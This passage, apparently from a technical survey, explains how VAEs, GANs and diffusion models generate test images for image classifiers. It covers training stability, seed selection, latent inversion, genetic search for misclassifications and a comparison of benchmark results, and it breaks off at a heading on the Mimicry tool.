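This loss allowed the researchers to simplify the rest of the GAN. Their model, R3GAN, starts from StyleGAN2 and drops its special features. On 256-pixel photographs of faces, with a fixed training budget, removing those features raised FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and modern network layers then lowered it to 7.05. Fully trained, R3GAN reached 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. So the loss improved the images mainly by allowing better networks to train without tricks.

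R3GAN's simplified design drops some features that are useful to testers, including the mapping network and the layered styles, which let a tester change an object's colour without changing its shape. Huang and colleagues also say that the model has no dedicated features for recovering the latent vector of an existing photograph, and they tried it on ImageNet only up to 64 × 64 pixels.

When a GAN is trained on a small dataset, its discriminator can memorise the real images. It then rejects everything else, including real images that it has not seen, and stops giving the generator useful guidance. A gap between its scores for training images and for held-out real images is a warning sign. The standard remedy is augmentation, which makes memorising harder by shifting, recolouring or cropping images at random before the discriminator sees them. The training program must augment real and generated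 images in the same way, or the generator will learn to produce shifted and recoloured pictures. Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) applies more of these changes when it detects memorising. Testers should leave out changes that alter the class or validity of an image. Mirroring, for example, suits most photographs of animals but not digits.

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) found in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* that enlarging a GAN without changing its settings often makes training diverge. In a wider network, each layer receives more inputs, so the same learning rate changes the output more at every update. They therefore set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the width, halving it when the number of channels doubles.

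A GAN's generator and discriminator losses are poor guides to progress because each depends on the other network, which is also changing. It is safer to save copies of the generator throughout training, compute FID for each, and count the classes in its output with a classifier other than the one under test. The last copy may not be the best. The tests will lack any kind of image that the chosen copy cannot produce.

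### Diffusion models: steady training and risky fine-tuning

Diffusion training is ordinary regression because the network predicts known noise, which stays the same however the network changes. There is no opposing network, so training doesn't circle as it can in a GAN. If the generator in the small GAN example had a regression loss of θ² instead, the same step size would multiply its error by 0.8 at every update. Early diffusion models were less dependable than this suggests, and Weissl and colleagues credit a standard training objective and explicit noise schedules with making training much more stable.

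The difficulty for a tester is the amount of computation. Maryam and colleagues found it infeasible to train Stable Diffusion from scratch on each dataset, so they adapted the public version 1.5 with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the network's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

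W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 8, the correction has 12,288 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. B normally starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. Because so few numbers change, fine-tuning needs less memory and time, and much of what the model learned before survives.

Fine-tuning with too many passes over a small set of images may make the model reproduce its training pictures and lose the variety for which the tester chose it. Comparing generated images with their closest training images will reveal this. The model can also adapt too little. On MNIST, the classifier recognised 87 of the 100 starting digits from the adapted Stable Diffusion, compared with 99 each for the VAE and the GAN. Maryam and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion, having been trained on colour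 images, had trouble adjusting to greyscale ones.

### Training and generation times on one graphics card

Maryam and colleagues ran all their generators on a single NVIDIA RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Training, minutes: VAE | GAN | Diffusion | One image, milliseconds: VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 9 | 405 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 961 |
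| SVHN | 93 | 86 | 572 | 4.07 | 1.75 | 1,213 |
| CIFAR-10 | 423 | 450 | 362 | 2.51 | 1.73 | 1,903 |
| ImageNet | 2,521 | 21,600 | 30 | 11.92 | 20.68 | 1,946 |

The reported training times, such as half an hour for diffusion and 15 days for the GAN on ImageNet, cover different amounts of work. The VAE and the GAN started with random weights and trained until they converged, whereas the diffusion times cover only five passes of LoRA fine-tuning on a model that somebody else had already trained at great expense. For ImageNet, the researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to just two classes, teddy bear and pizza, one at a time, and they do not state whether the 30 minutes covers one class or both. A tester who needed all 1,000 classes would have to fine-tune for far longer or use the public model as it is.

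Diffusion fine-tuning time for the other three datasets depended mostly on the number of images. If the researchers used the standard training sets, it was roughly 7 minutes per 1,000 images for each dataset. The VAE's training time rose from 6 minutes on MNIST to 423 minutes on CIFAR-10, partly because the researchers used larger networks for harder datasets.

The generation times are more comparable, since each is the delay a tester would experience with that model on that card. On CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion was about 1,100 times slower than the GAN. The benchmark's search examines up to 250 rounds of 25 images for one seed. Producing all 6,250 images would take about 11 seconds with the GAN and 3.3 hours with Stable Diffusion, excluding the classifier's time. Most searches stop sooner, but a tester still has time to try far fewer seeds with Stable Diffusion.

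A test with a slow generator can still be fast if the search needs few images. Weißl and colleagues timed three tools on ImageNet with the same kind of classifier. Their own tool HyNeA, which uses gradients to steer a diffusion model, took 94 seconds per test case and queried the classifier about 25 times. Mimicry, a StyleGAN tool also from Weißl and colleagues, took 109 seconds and about 2,500 queries. The diffusion tool from Maryam and colleagues, which makes random changes, took 206 seconds. On photographs of faces, Mimicry used a smaller generator and took 52 seconds per case, compared with 221 for HyNeA, but it almost never changed the classifier's answer. The time needed per confirmed failure also depends on how people judge the images.

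### What outside training data does to a test

Maryam and colleagues describe each generator as trained on the same data as the classifier under test. For Stable Diffusion, this is true only of the fine-tuning. It was pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images from the web, while the VAEs and GANs were trained only on the dataset in question. When Stable Diffusion does better on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the reason could be the diffusion process, the size of the network or the extra images. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 alone would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark does not include one.

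Training a generator on outside data can help, because one trained only on the classifier's training set tends to have the same gaps as that set. If the set shows castles only under cloudy skies, for example, the generator will seldom produce one under a clear sky, and the tester will seldom see the classifier fail on such an image. A generator trained on castles in all weathers can produce the missing images. Outside data also provides a usable generator for testers who have only a few hundred images of their own or no access to the classifier's training data.

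The breadth of web training data makes failures harder to interpret. For example, a classifier may sort parts on a production line that are always photographed from above under the same lamp, while a web-trained model may draw those parts on a kitchen table at sunset. Misclassifying such a picture is a failure by the usual definition, but it may have no bearing on the classifier's work. Web captions may also follow different rules from the dataset's labels, so the same class name may cover different images for the generator and the classifier. And since web collections can include photographs from public test sets, a seemingly new picture may be close to one on which developers have already evaluated the classifier.

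A generator trained on the classifier's own data, as in Mimicry, supports the narrower but clearer conclusion that the classifier failed on images resembling those it was trained to classify. Testers with enough resources could use both kinds of generator and report the results separately.

Outside data can also distort measurements of realism. FID compares images through the features of an Inception network trained on ImageNet. Some GANs use an ImageNet classifier inside their discriminator, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this lowers FID without making the images look better to people. On CIFAR-10, one such model, StyleGAN-XL, has a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96, where lower is better) but covers less of the variety in the real images, with a recall of 0.47 against 0.57.

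### One-step diffusion and the return of GANs

Researchers have put much effort into speeding up sampling from diffusion models. They cannot just skip the intermediate steps, because a single run of the denoiser at high noise gives a blurred average, as in the two-value example. A one-step model has to learn to produce the end of the sequence directly. Most recent one-step models build on flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and learn the direction from noise to image.

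Image generators are usually tested on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. The figures below come from comparisons in *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation* (Unneberg, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the model SBM, and *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026), which introduced CAT. Lower FID is better. The multi-step models need two network runs at each step. SiT runs the same network with and without the class, and exaggerates the difference so that the class shows more clearly. RAE+DiT-DH uses a small, briefly trained guide model for the second run.

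| Model | Kind | Network runs per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 | Multi-step flow | 500 | 2.06 |
| RAE+DiT-DH-XL | Multi-step diffusion | 100 | 1.13 |
| MeanFlow-XL/2 | One-step flow | 1 | 3.43 |
| iMF-XL/2 | One-step flow | 1 | 1.72 |
| SBM-XL | One-step flow | 1 | 1.61 |
| W-Flow-XL/2 | One-step, with pretrained features | 1 | 1.29 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| GAT-XL/2 | GAN | 1 | 2.18 |
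| CAT-H/2 | GAN | 1 | 1.56 |

Maryam and colleagues used BigGAN for ImageNet, so their results are weak evidence of what a GAN can do now. GAT is the enlarged GAN from 2025, and CAT is its successor. CAT makes rough versions of the image inside the generator and adds a penalty that keeps them consistent with the final one. Hyun and colleagues report that CAT needed about a seventeenth of iMF's training computation. Both GAT and CAT also depend on data beyond ImageNet, because they work on the codes of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and use DINOv2, an image network trained on a large outside collection.

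In May 2026, the best one-step FID was 1.29, from W-Flow in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026). In September, *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reached 1.11 in a few steps, and in October a one-step model in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) achieved a lower FID than RAE+DiT-DH. The speed gap between diffusion and GANs has largely closed on this dataset. iMF uses about 175 billion operations per image and CAT about 167 billion.

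FID understates how far generated images are from real ones. SBM-XL is as close to the training data as ImageNet's validation images are when distance is measured on the Inception features that FID uses. Unneberg and colleagues also measured distances on four other networks that capture the content of an image, and these were 5 to 12 times larger for SBM-XL than for the validation images. FID is also computed on randomly drawn images, whereas a tester changes the latent vector until the image nears a decision boundary.

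The stability gap has closed less, because one-step training gives up part of what made diffusion stable. The correct image for a given noise vector isn't known in advance, so the training target has to come from a slower teacher model, a discriminator or the network's own current output. In the last case, the target moves as the network learns, which can make training fragile. *Isthmus* (2026) reports that two CIFAR-10 runs of a one-step flow model with different random seeds ended with FIDs more than 20 apart. The runs used settings designed for ImageNet, which gave the model almost no practice at going from noise to image in one step. Redirecting 5% of the training examples to this task reduced the FID difference to less than 1.

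The problems of GANs return when a discriminator supplies the training target. Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a one-step version of Stable Diffusion XL this way in *ROAD*. Training collapsed when the trainable part of the discriminator was a plain Transformer. With a restrained version, the images improved quickly, then oscillated in quality and slowly got worse. The decline looked like memorising, but ADA and a similar augmentation method barely helped. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator used the same random mixing of image features throughout training, and both networks had adapted to it. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 updates kept the images improving.

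Most testers will have to use models that others have trained. Training SBM-XL took 840 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would occupy an RTX 3090 for about nine months at its peak single-precision speed. Adapting a released model to a tester's own images takes less compute. However, *Continuous Adversarial MeanFlow for Few-Step Generative Adaptation from Any Parameterization* (2026) reports that after plain fine-tuning, samples generated in a few steps can be indistinguishable from noise. One of the more elaborate adaptation methods it compares had an average FID of about 16 over five small datasets with 250 steps, but 81 with four steps. Testers should therefore check an adapted model at the number of steps they plan to use.

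## Choosing a starting image and searching for a failure

Once a generator works, the tester needs a starting image, or seed. Every later image in the search is assigned the seed's intended class, so a wrong label on the seed invalidates the whole search. VAEs, GANs and diffusion models differ in how they supply the seed's latent vector and class.

### Where the intended class comes from

With a VAE, the tester encodes a labelled image from the classifier's test set and takes the class from the label people gave that image. Kang and colleagues started their searches this way, and Maryam and colleagues do the same in their benchmark. The label is as reliable as the dataset, but it describes the original image, and the rebuilt image may be too blurred to show that class.

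With a conditional GAN, the tester draws the latent vector at random and chooses the class. The discriminator also receives the class label during training, so it can reject a realistic image that doesn't match the label. Dunn and colleagues point out that this gives a tester new labelled seeds on demand, whereas a test set is finite. However, nobody has checked that the generated image matches its label.

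A text-to-image diffusion model takes random noise and a prompt that names the domain and the class. Its guidance scale sets how closely the image follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues used a scale of 3.5 to make seeds and 1.4 during the search. They say this promotes adherence to the label during the search, but by their own description of the scale, a lower value loosens the link to the prompt. Changing the scale also means the same noise can give a slightly different picture once the search begins.

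### Recovering a latent vector from a real image

A tester who wants to start a GAN or a diffusion model from a real, labelled image must first find a latent vector for it, which is called inversion. One method for a GAN is to start with a random z and adjust it by gradient descent until the generated image matches the real one. *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that this method recovered the true vector in all 1,000 experiments on a small convolutional GAN. For this to work, the program had to replace any number in z that left its permitted range with a random number from inside the range.

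In those experiments, a true vector existed. A real photograph may not have one, because the GAN may be unable to produce that image. A GAN that rarely generates cars from behind will reconstruct a rear view as something else. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) lists this lack of variety as a severe problem for inversion.

Inversion matches the image more closely when it can adjust more numbers. In StyleGAN, for instance, using a separate w for each of the 18 layers gives 9,216 adjustable numbers instead of 512. But *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) found that a larger space also weakens the fit between the recovered vector and what the GAN has learned, so later changes to the vector have less predictable effects. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) therefore judges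 an inversion by both how well the vector rebuilds the image and how well it can be edited. Editing probably matters more for testing, because the search for a failure consists entirely of edits, while a slightly inaccurate copy does no harm if people still see the intended class.

Inverting a diffusion model usually means running a deterministic sampler called DDIM in reverse, adding the predicted noise at each step instead of removing it. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) explains why each reverse step is approximate. Going back from x_{t−1} to the noisier x_t requires the network's noise prediction for x_t, which isn't available yet. The program uses the prediction for x_{t−1} instead, which introduces a small error.

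In the two-value example, a start at 0.50 had reached 0.57 when the noise level was 0.25. Working backwards with the substitute prediction gives 0.37, 0.38 and 0.52, instead of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.50. Running the model forwards again from 0.52 leads to 0.59, so the copy differs a little from the original. *FreeInv* (2025) describes the same drift in real images.

The recovered noise also keeps traces of the picture, which Staniszewski and colleagues measured in several models. In one trained on CIFAR-10, the strongest correlations between nearby values averaged 0.38, compared with 0.04 in true random noise. The values should have a standard deviation of 1, but it was only 0.34 in plain areas such as sky and 0.46 elsewhere. In Stable Diffusion XL, the standard deviations were closer to 1, at 0.87 in plain areas and 0.96 elsewhere. Edits and blends made from such noise were worse, especially in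 the plain areas.

Most of the extra error in plain areas arises in the first tenth of the inversion steps. Staniszewski and colleagues replaced the first steps with ordinary random noise, which removed the correlations without making the rebuilt images worse. Maryam and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing their GAN and diffusion seeds at random, so only their VAE searches start from real images.

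### Seeds that the classifier gets wrong

Before searching, the benchmark program shows each seed's image to the classifier under test and drops the seed if the answer differs from the intended class. The number that survived varied a great deal:

| Usable seeds out of 100 | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 99 | 87 |
| SVHN | 66 | 84 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 69 | 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 | 85 | 87 |
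| ImageNet, pizza | 25 | 99 | 73 |

The filter makes sense because Maryam and colleagues want to find small changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the classifier must get the starting image right. The classifier's agreement also provides evidence, with no extra work, that the generator produced what the tester asked for.

But the filter removes two kinds of image. Of the 31 CIFAR-10 images that the GAN lost, one might be a brown smear that nobody would call a dog, and another might be a clear dog that the classifier labels a cat. The second is what the tester is looking for, and the tester had to generate only one image to find it. The program discards both without showing either to a person.

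The filter can also let a bad seed through. Suppose the tester asks for a 4 and the generator draws something most people would read as a 9. If the classifier labels it "4", the filter keeps it. The search may then count a change to "9" as a failure, even though "9" is the correct label.

Having people judge the rejected seeds would recover the lost failures and would take little work, since there are at most 100 of these seeds per generator and dataset. For a VAE, it also helps to compare the classifier's answers on the original and rebuilt images. If the classifier gets the original wrong too, the ordinary test set had already exposed the mistake.

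Success rates normally count only the usable seeds. A VAE search that succeeds on every usable teddy bear seed therefore has a 100% success rate, even though it produces only 14 classifier failures from 100 attempts.

### One genetic algorithm for all three families

Maryam and colleagues then run the same genetic algorithm for every generator. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates, here latent vectors, and repeatedly replaces the worst with altered combinations of the best. To rank them, it gives each image x a fitness:

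fitness(x) = score of the intended class − highest score of any other class

If a classifier gives an image of a 4 a score of 0.62 for "4" and 0.30 for "9", the fitness is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. The tester tries to lower this value. At a fitness of 0, the image is on the decision boundary, and a negative value means the classifier's prediction has changed.

The search for one seed goes as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the seed's latent vector and change each by adding δε, where ε is a fresh vector of standard normal noise and δ is the step size.
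2. Generate the 25 images, run the classifier on them and compute their fitness.
3. If the lowest fitness is negative, return that image and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the 10 vectors with the lowest fitness. If the best fitness is the same as in the last round, double δ. If it has changed, reset δ to its initial value.
5. Make 15 new vectors. For each, pick two of the 10 at random, cut both at the same random point, and join the first part of one to the second part of the other (single-point crossover). Add δε to the result.
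6. Clamp the new vectors, which means moving any number outside the range seen in the generator's latent vectors back to the nearest limit. Return to step 2 with the 10 old and 15 new vectors, for at most 250 rounds.

An invented run for a seed of the digit 4 might look like this, with the best image of each round:

| Round | Step used | Score for "4" | Best other score | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
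| Seed | – | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 1 | δ | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | δ | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2δ | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 4 | δ | 0.45 | 0.48 | −0.03 |

Round 2 brings no improvement, so the step size doubles. Round 3 brings an improvement, and the step size returns to normal. In round 4 the predicted class changes and the search stops.

Doubling the step is useful because a classifier often gives a clean image a score very close to 1. When the score for "4" is 0.9999999, a tiny change to the image may not measurably change the fitness, which leaves the algorithm no basis for choosing among candidates. Larger steps eventually produce a measurable difference. However, any improvement resets the step, so a search can go on for many rounds with only tiny gains.

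The 10 best vectors survive each round unchanged, so the best fitness cannot get worse after the first round, provided that a vector always gives the same image. A full search of 250 rounds generates 6,250 images, but only 3,760 are different because the survivors' images are generated again each round. Reusing the survivors' scores would cut Stable Diffusion's time for a full CIFAR-10 search from 3.3 hours to about two.

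The fitness formula doesn't check whether the image is still a 4, or still a digit. The search also stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, so many of its failures will be near-ties, as in the example. Dunn and colleagues define a stricter failure, in which the wrong class must lead the right one by a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2, the search above would have to continue.

### Why the average of two good vectors can be a bad one

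Step 5 cuts and joins the two parents instead of averaging them. Averaging vectors that start from different seeds would be a serious mistake for geometric reasons.

The starting noise for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a vector of 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each square averages 1, so the length is close to √16,384 = 128. With so many entries, the squares above and below 1 largely offset each other, so the length has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Almost every noise vector the model has received had a length between 126 and 130.

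In the average of two independent vectors, each entry is half the sum of two independent numbers, so its variance is ½ and the average has a length of about √(16,384/2), or 90.5. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (Landolsi and Kahl, 2025) shows that, in general, the average of N such vectors has length √(L/N), where L is the number of entries. A length of 90.5 is more than 50 standard deviations below normal, so the model was not trained on anything like it. For a GAN whose vectors have 100 entries, the usual length is about 10 and the average of two vectors has a length of about 7, which is only four standard deviations below normal. Even so, *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) found that images from the middle of a straight line between two GAN vectors were visibly weaker.

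In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) changed only the length of a Stable Diffusion vector and found that image quality fell as the length moved away from 128. They then inverted pairs of ImageNet photographs of the same class, generated images from three points between each pair of vectors, and used a separate classifier to count how many of the images showed that class.

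| Path between the two vectors | Images that show the class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0% | 50.59 |
| Spherical interpolation | 30.41% | 18.44 |
| Path optimised to keep the usual length | 51.59% | 6.78 |

Spherical interpolation follows an arc instead of a straight line. If θ is the angle between vectors a and b, the point a fraction t of the way along is

[sin((1 − t)θ) · a + sin(tθ) · b] / sin θ

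Two independent vectors of this size are almost exactly at right angles, so the formula gives about 0.71a + 0.71b at the halfway point, which again has a length of 128. The length stays the same because the squares of the weights add up to 1. In a plain average, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and their squares add up to only ½. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that, as the number of entries grows, spherical interpolation preserves the input distribution the model was trained on, while linear interpolation does not.

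The correct length does not guarantee a good image, as the 30% in the table indicates. One reason may be that inverted vectors are not truly random. Landolsi and Kahl found that these vectors often share a small bias, and that stretching an average of N vectors back to the usual length multiplies the bias by about √N. They also added small opposite offsets to two of the four channels in the top quarter of the starting noise. This disturbed the generated image far more than adding the same offsets to the finished code, so the denoising network itself was sensitive to the unusual noise.

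Crossover by cutting and joining avoids the length problem, since each number comes unchanged from one parent. If both parents are ordinary random vectors, so is the child. In this search, averaging would have done little harm, because all 25 vectors descend from one seed and are nearly identical. Averaging is riskier when a tester combines different seeds, for example to look for the boundary between a cat and a dog. It may cause less trouble with VAEs. When Kang and colleagues moved in a straight line between the encodings of two images, the pictures in between stayed fairly plausible.

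Mutation causes a milder problem in the opposite direction, because adding noise makes a vector longer. If the range comes from 1,000 random Stable Diffusion vectors, it should run from about −5.4 to 5.4. The larger of the two initial steps that Maryam and colleagues tried is a thousandth of the range, or about 0.011, and has almost no effect on the length. After six doublings in a row, the step is 0.69, and one mutation increases the length from 128 to about 156.

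Clamping would barely change this vector, because it limits each number separately and very few would exceed 5.4. A vector of all 5s, which has a length of 640, would not change at all. Maryam and colleagues say that clamping was essential for valid images in their preliminary experiments. It does stop individual numbers from growing too large, but it does not keep the whole vector in the region where the generator was trained.

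*Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025) uses a mutation that does:

new vector = √(1 − β²) · old vector + β · noise

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, as in spherical interpolation, so a random starting vector keeps its usual length however often it mutates. A partly denoised image needs a different rule because it no longer follows a normal distribution. For models that add fresh noise at each step, *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) blends the two parents' entire noise sequences, not just their starting vectors.

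### How fair is a shared search?

Earlier tools differed in their generator, search method, fitness and budget all at once, so a better result could have come from any of them. The benchmark removes this source of confusion by using one algorithm and giving each generator the same classifier, fitness formula, population size and number of rounds. The same team has since packaged the search as a tool with these settings as defaults. In *GIFTbench* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues say that applying one configuration to all three families ensures a fair comparison.

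That is true of the search procedure but less so of its effects. The initial step is one ten-thousandth or one thousandth of the range of each generator's latent values. For a GAN with 100 normally distributed numbers, the larger step is about 0.009, close to the 0.011 for Stable Diffusion, and in both cases one mutation moves the vector by about 1% of its length. But the same 1% change may alter a GAN's image more or less than a diffusion model's. If one family reaches failures in fewer rounds, the reason may be that its images change more per round. A tester could instead choose the step for each generator so that one mutation makes the same average visible difference to the image.

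The search budget is measured in rounds, and a round takes far longer with a diffusion model than with a VAE or GAN. The shared search also does not use a GAN's layers, edit a diffusion model's prompt or follow gradients through any of the generators, so it compares them under a simple random search rather than at their best.

The models also differ in conditioning. Throughout the search, the GAN receives a class label and the diffusion model a prompt, which guide the image towards the intended class. The benchmark's VAEs are unconditional, so nothing keeps the image in its class once the search changes the latent vector. If the VAE's 4s turn into 9s more often than the other models' do, the missing label could be the reason, but testing this would require running a conditional VAE through the same search.

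## Controlling VAEs and GANs through their latent vectors

Most other tools use a feature specific to one generator, such as a VAE's encoder or a StyleGAN's layers, instead of a shared search like the benchmark's. This gives testers more control over the image but makes the tools harder to compare.

### SINVAD: the nearest vector that changes the answer

SINVAD, which Kang and colleagues built around a VAE, starts from a real test image i₀ and encodes it as a latent vector E(i₀). It makes a population of candidates by adding standard normal noise to this vector, decodes each candidate into an image i, and gives the image a fitness, where lower is better:

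f(i) = ∞ if the classifier gives i the same class as i₀

f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise

Suppose the seed is a 7. A candidate that the classifier still labels "7" is useless, and one labeled "9" at a distance of 6 from the seed is better than one labeled "2" at a distance of 8. A genetic algorithm then recombines and mutates the best candidates to find one even closer to the seed.

This search starts far from the seed. The MNIST VAE has 400 latent numbers, so the starting noise has a length of about √400 = 20, which is typical of a vector drawn from the prior. Early candidates can therefore look quite unlike the seed, and the search moves them closer to it for as long as the classifier's answer stays changed. The benchmark's search instead begins next to the seed and stops at the first changed answer. SINVAD's formula gives all candidates the same infinite fitness until one changes the answer,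 so at first the search has no basis for preferring any of them.

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, the 2024 journal extension by the same researchers, adds a step that resets randomly chosen entries to the seed's values. This undoes changes that contribute nothing, and the search converges much faster.

SINVAD looks for the nearest vector that changes the classifier's answer. That vector lies just across the decision boundary, so the classifier's two highest scores for the resulting image are nearly equal. In the journal extension, the gap between these scores averaged 0.06 for SINVAD's MNIST images and almost 1 for ordinary test images. On ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the gaps were 0.04 and 0.20, as the classifier was already unsure about many ordinary images.

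### Images that confuse people too

The extension also includes a large study of how people see these images. The researchers took 100 seeds and used SINVAD to push each one to the decision boundary between its own class and another. They then used two pixel-changing attacks to push the same seed to the same boundary. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two ratings into one number:

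confusion score = 5 − |rating for one class − rating for the other|

Someone who sees a clear 7 might rate "7" at 5 and "9" at 1, which gives a confusion score of 1. Ratings of 3 and 3 give the maximum score of 5.

People found SINVAD's version of an image more confusing than the original or either attack's version for 55% of the MNIST seeds and 58% of the seeds from EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters. The difference from the nearest pixel attack was small to medium. People also took slightly longer over SINVAD's digits, averaging 7.2 seconds compared with 6.1 for real ones.

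Static could also get a high confusion score, because people would rate it 1 for both classes. The researchers therefore added the two ratings. The sum is about 6 (5 + 1) for a clear 7 and about 2 for static. SINVAD's MNIST images averaged 6.12, close to the 6.24 for real digits.

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* takes people's confusion as evidence that the VAE has learned what digits look like. A pixel attack can fool a classifier while the image remains an obvious 7, but a search limited to digit-like images has to make the digit itself ambiguous. This is a reasonable argument about the search space, but a tester who wants confirmed failures needs images that people can label clearly. If people see an image as equally a 7 and a 9, neither answer from the classifier is wrong. Riccio and Tonella measured 58% label preservation for SINVAD on MNIST, as one would expect from such images.

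SINVAD may be better suited to finding pairs of classes whose training labels have been mixed up, a task that doesn't depend on the label of each generated image. The researchers picked pairs of classes that classifiers rarely confuse, such as 0 and 1, and trained classifiers on data in which they had swapped some of the labels within a pair. For each classifier, they counted how often SINVAD could turn a seed of one class into an image that the classifier assigned to the other. With at most 10% of the labels mixed, the rise in SINVAD's success rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the amount of mixing on MNIST and 0.83 on ImageNet-32, compared with 0.53 and 0.45 for the classifier's error rate on the test set. With 20% or more mixed, the test-set error rate reflected the amount of mixing about as well as SINVAD did. A developer can use SINVAD to find pairs of classes to check, but the researchers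 measured the rise from a classifier trained on clean labels, which a developer with suspect data may not have.

### How much the VAE matters

A VAE with a very small latent vector can change an image's class before the search begins. In the extension's tests, VAEs with one or two latent numbers reconstructed an unusual 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9. Above about 10 numbers, the size made little difference on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). Accuracy began to fall once the latent vector had more numbers than the image had pixels. The researchers suggest choosing a small vector from the range where accuracy has levelled off, since smaller spaces are quicker to search. Fully connected layers did slightly better than convolutional ones on these simple images.

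Photographs need a stronger VAE. A classifier for ten ImageNet-32 classes correctly classified 67.4% of the original test images. Its accuracy fell to 32.6% when a simple VAE reconstructed the same images, but only to 59.5% when a "very deep" VAE did. The blur that testers associate with VAEs therefore depends heavily on which VAE they use. Training the very deep model took up to 99 GB of graphics memory, and the researchers used a copy that others had trained.

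### Changing features inside a GAN

The entries of a conditional GAN's latent vector have no obvious meaning. Dunn and colleagues leave them and the class alone, and change the image while the generator is making it. The generator is a chain of layers, and each layer g_i turns the previous layer's output a into a new grid of numbers. The tool adds an adjustable grid p_i of the same size:

g′_i(a) = g_i(a) + p_i

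When every p_i is zero, the generator produces the seed. The later layers generate the rest of the picture to fit any change, so a small addition in an early layer can move a dog across a lawn and leave grass where the dog was.

The program starts with all additions at zero and adjusts them by gradient descent to lower

L(p) = highest score of any class except the target − score of the target + c

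where the target is a wrong class chosen in advance and c is the required margin. It stops when L falls below zero. With c = 0.2, a score of 0.6 for the target and 0.3 for the next class, L is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.1, and the test is finished. The additions grow slowly from zero, which limits how far the image strays from the seed. One test took about 0.8 minutes. The gradient has to pass through the classifier as well as the generator, so the tester needs access to the classifier's internals, which SINVAD does not require when it looks for changed answers.

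Early layers of the generator affect shape and layout, and late ones affect edges and fine texture, so the choice of layers determines what kind of change the classifier has to withstand. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) measured how large the additions had to be to make an ImageNet classifier predict a wrong class that had been chosen at random. The sizes are comparable only within a column.

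| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet50 trained to resist pixel changes, version 1 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50 trained to resist pixel changes, version 2 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Training ResNet50 against pixel changes made it much harder to fool by altering fine detail, but much easier to fool by altering shape and layout. A tester who changed only pixels would have missed the second effect.

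Generated seeds may not show the class the tester asked for, even when the classifier assigns them to it. In the same experiment, five people judged each unaltered image that the classifier had assigned to the intended class. For each classifier and group of layers, they judged about 192 such images and decided by majority vote that about 53 of them, more than a quarter, did not show that class. Some of these rejections may come from people who don't know ImageNet's finer categories.

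In the 2021 study, Dunn and colleagues generated 200 tests for each classifier with a planted fault and counted those in which the irrelevant feature had visibly changed in the direction that would reveal the fault. For the castle classifier, this happened in 67% of the tests that began with a palace and 73% of those that began with a castle. The figures were 94% and 88% for a classifier that separated alps from volcanoes by colour strength, but only 15% and 16% for one that separated coffee mugs from cups by the side the handle was on.

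Another classifier labelled fruit "orange" if the picture contained leaves and "lemon" if it didn't. Of the tests that started from oranges, 69% exposed the fault by removing leaves. Only 11% of those that started from lemons exposed it, most likely because the GAN seldom produces lemons surrounded by leaves.

Dunn and colleagues also took tests that had fooled EfficientNet-B4 and ran them on two classifiers trained to resist pixel changes. These classifiers correctly classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-based tests, close to their accuracy on ordinary images, but only 27% and 24% of the GAN-based tests. Part of the gap could be due to GAN-based images that no longer show the class they are labelled with. But if a fifth of them had changed class, that alone would reduce 56% only to about 45%. The GAN-based tests must also expose faults that training against pixel changes does not repair.

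### Mimicry: blending towards the second choice

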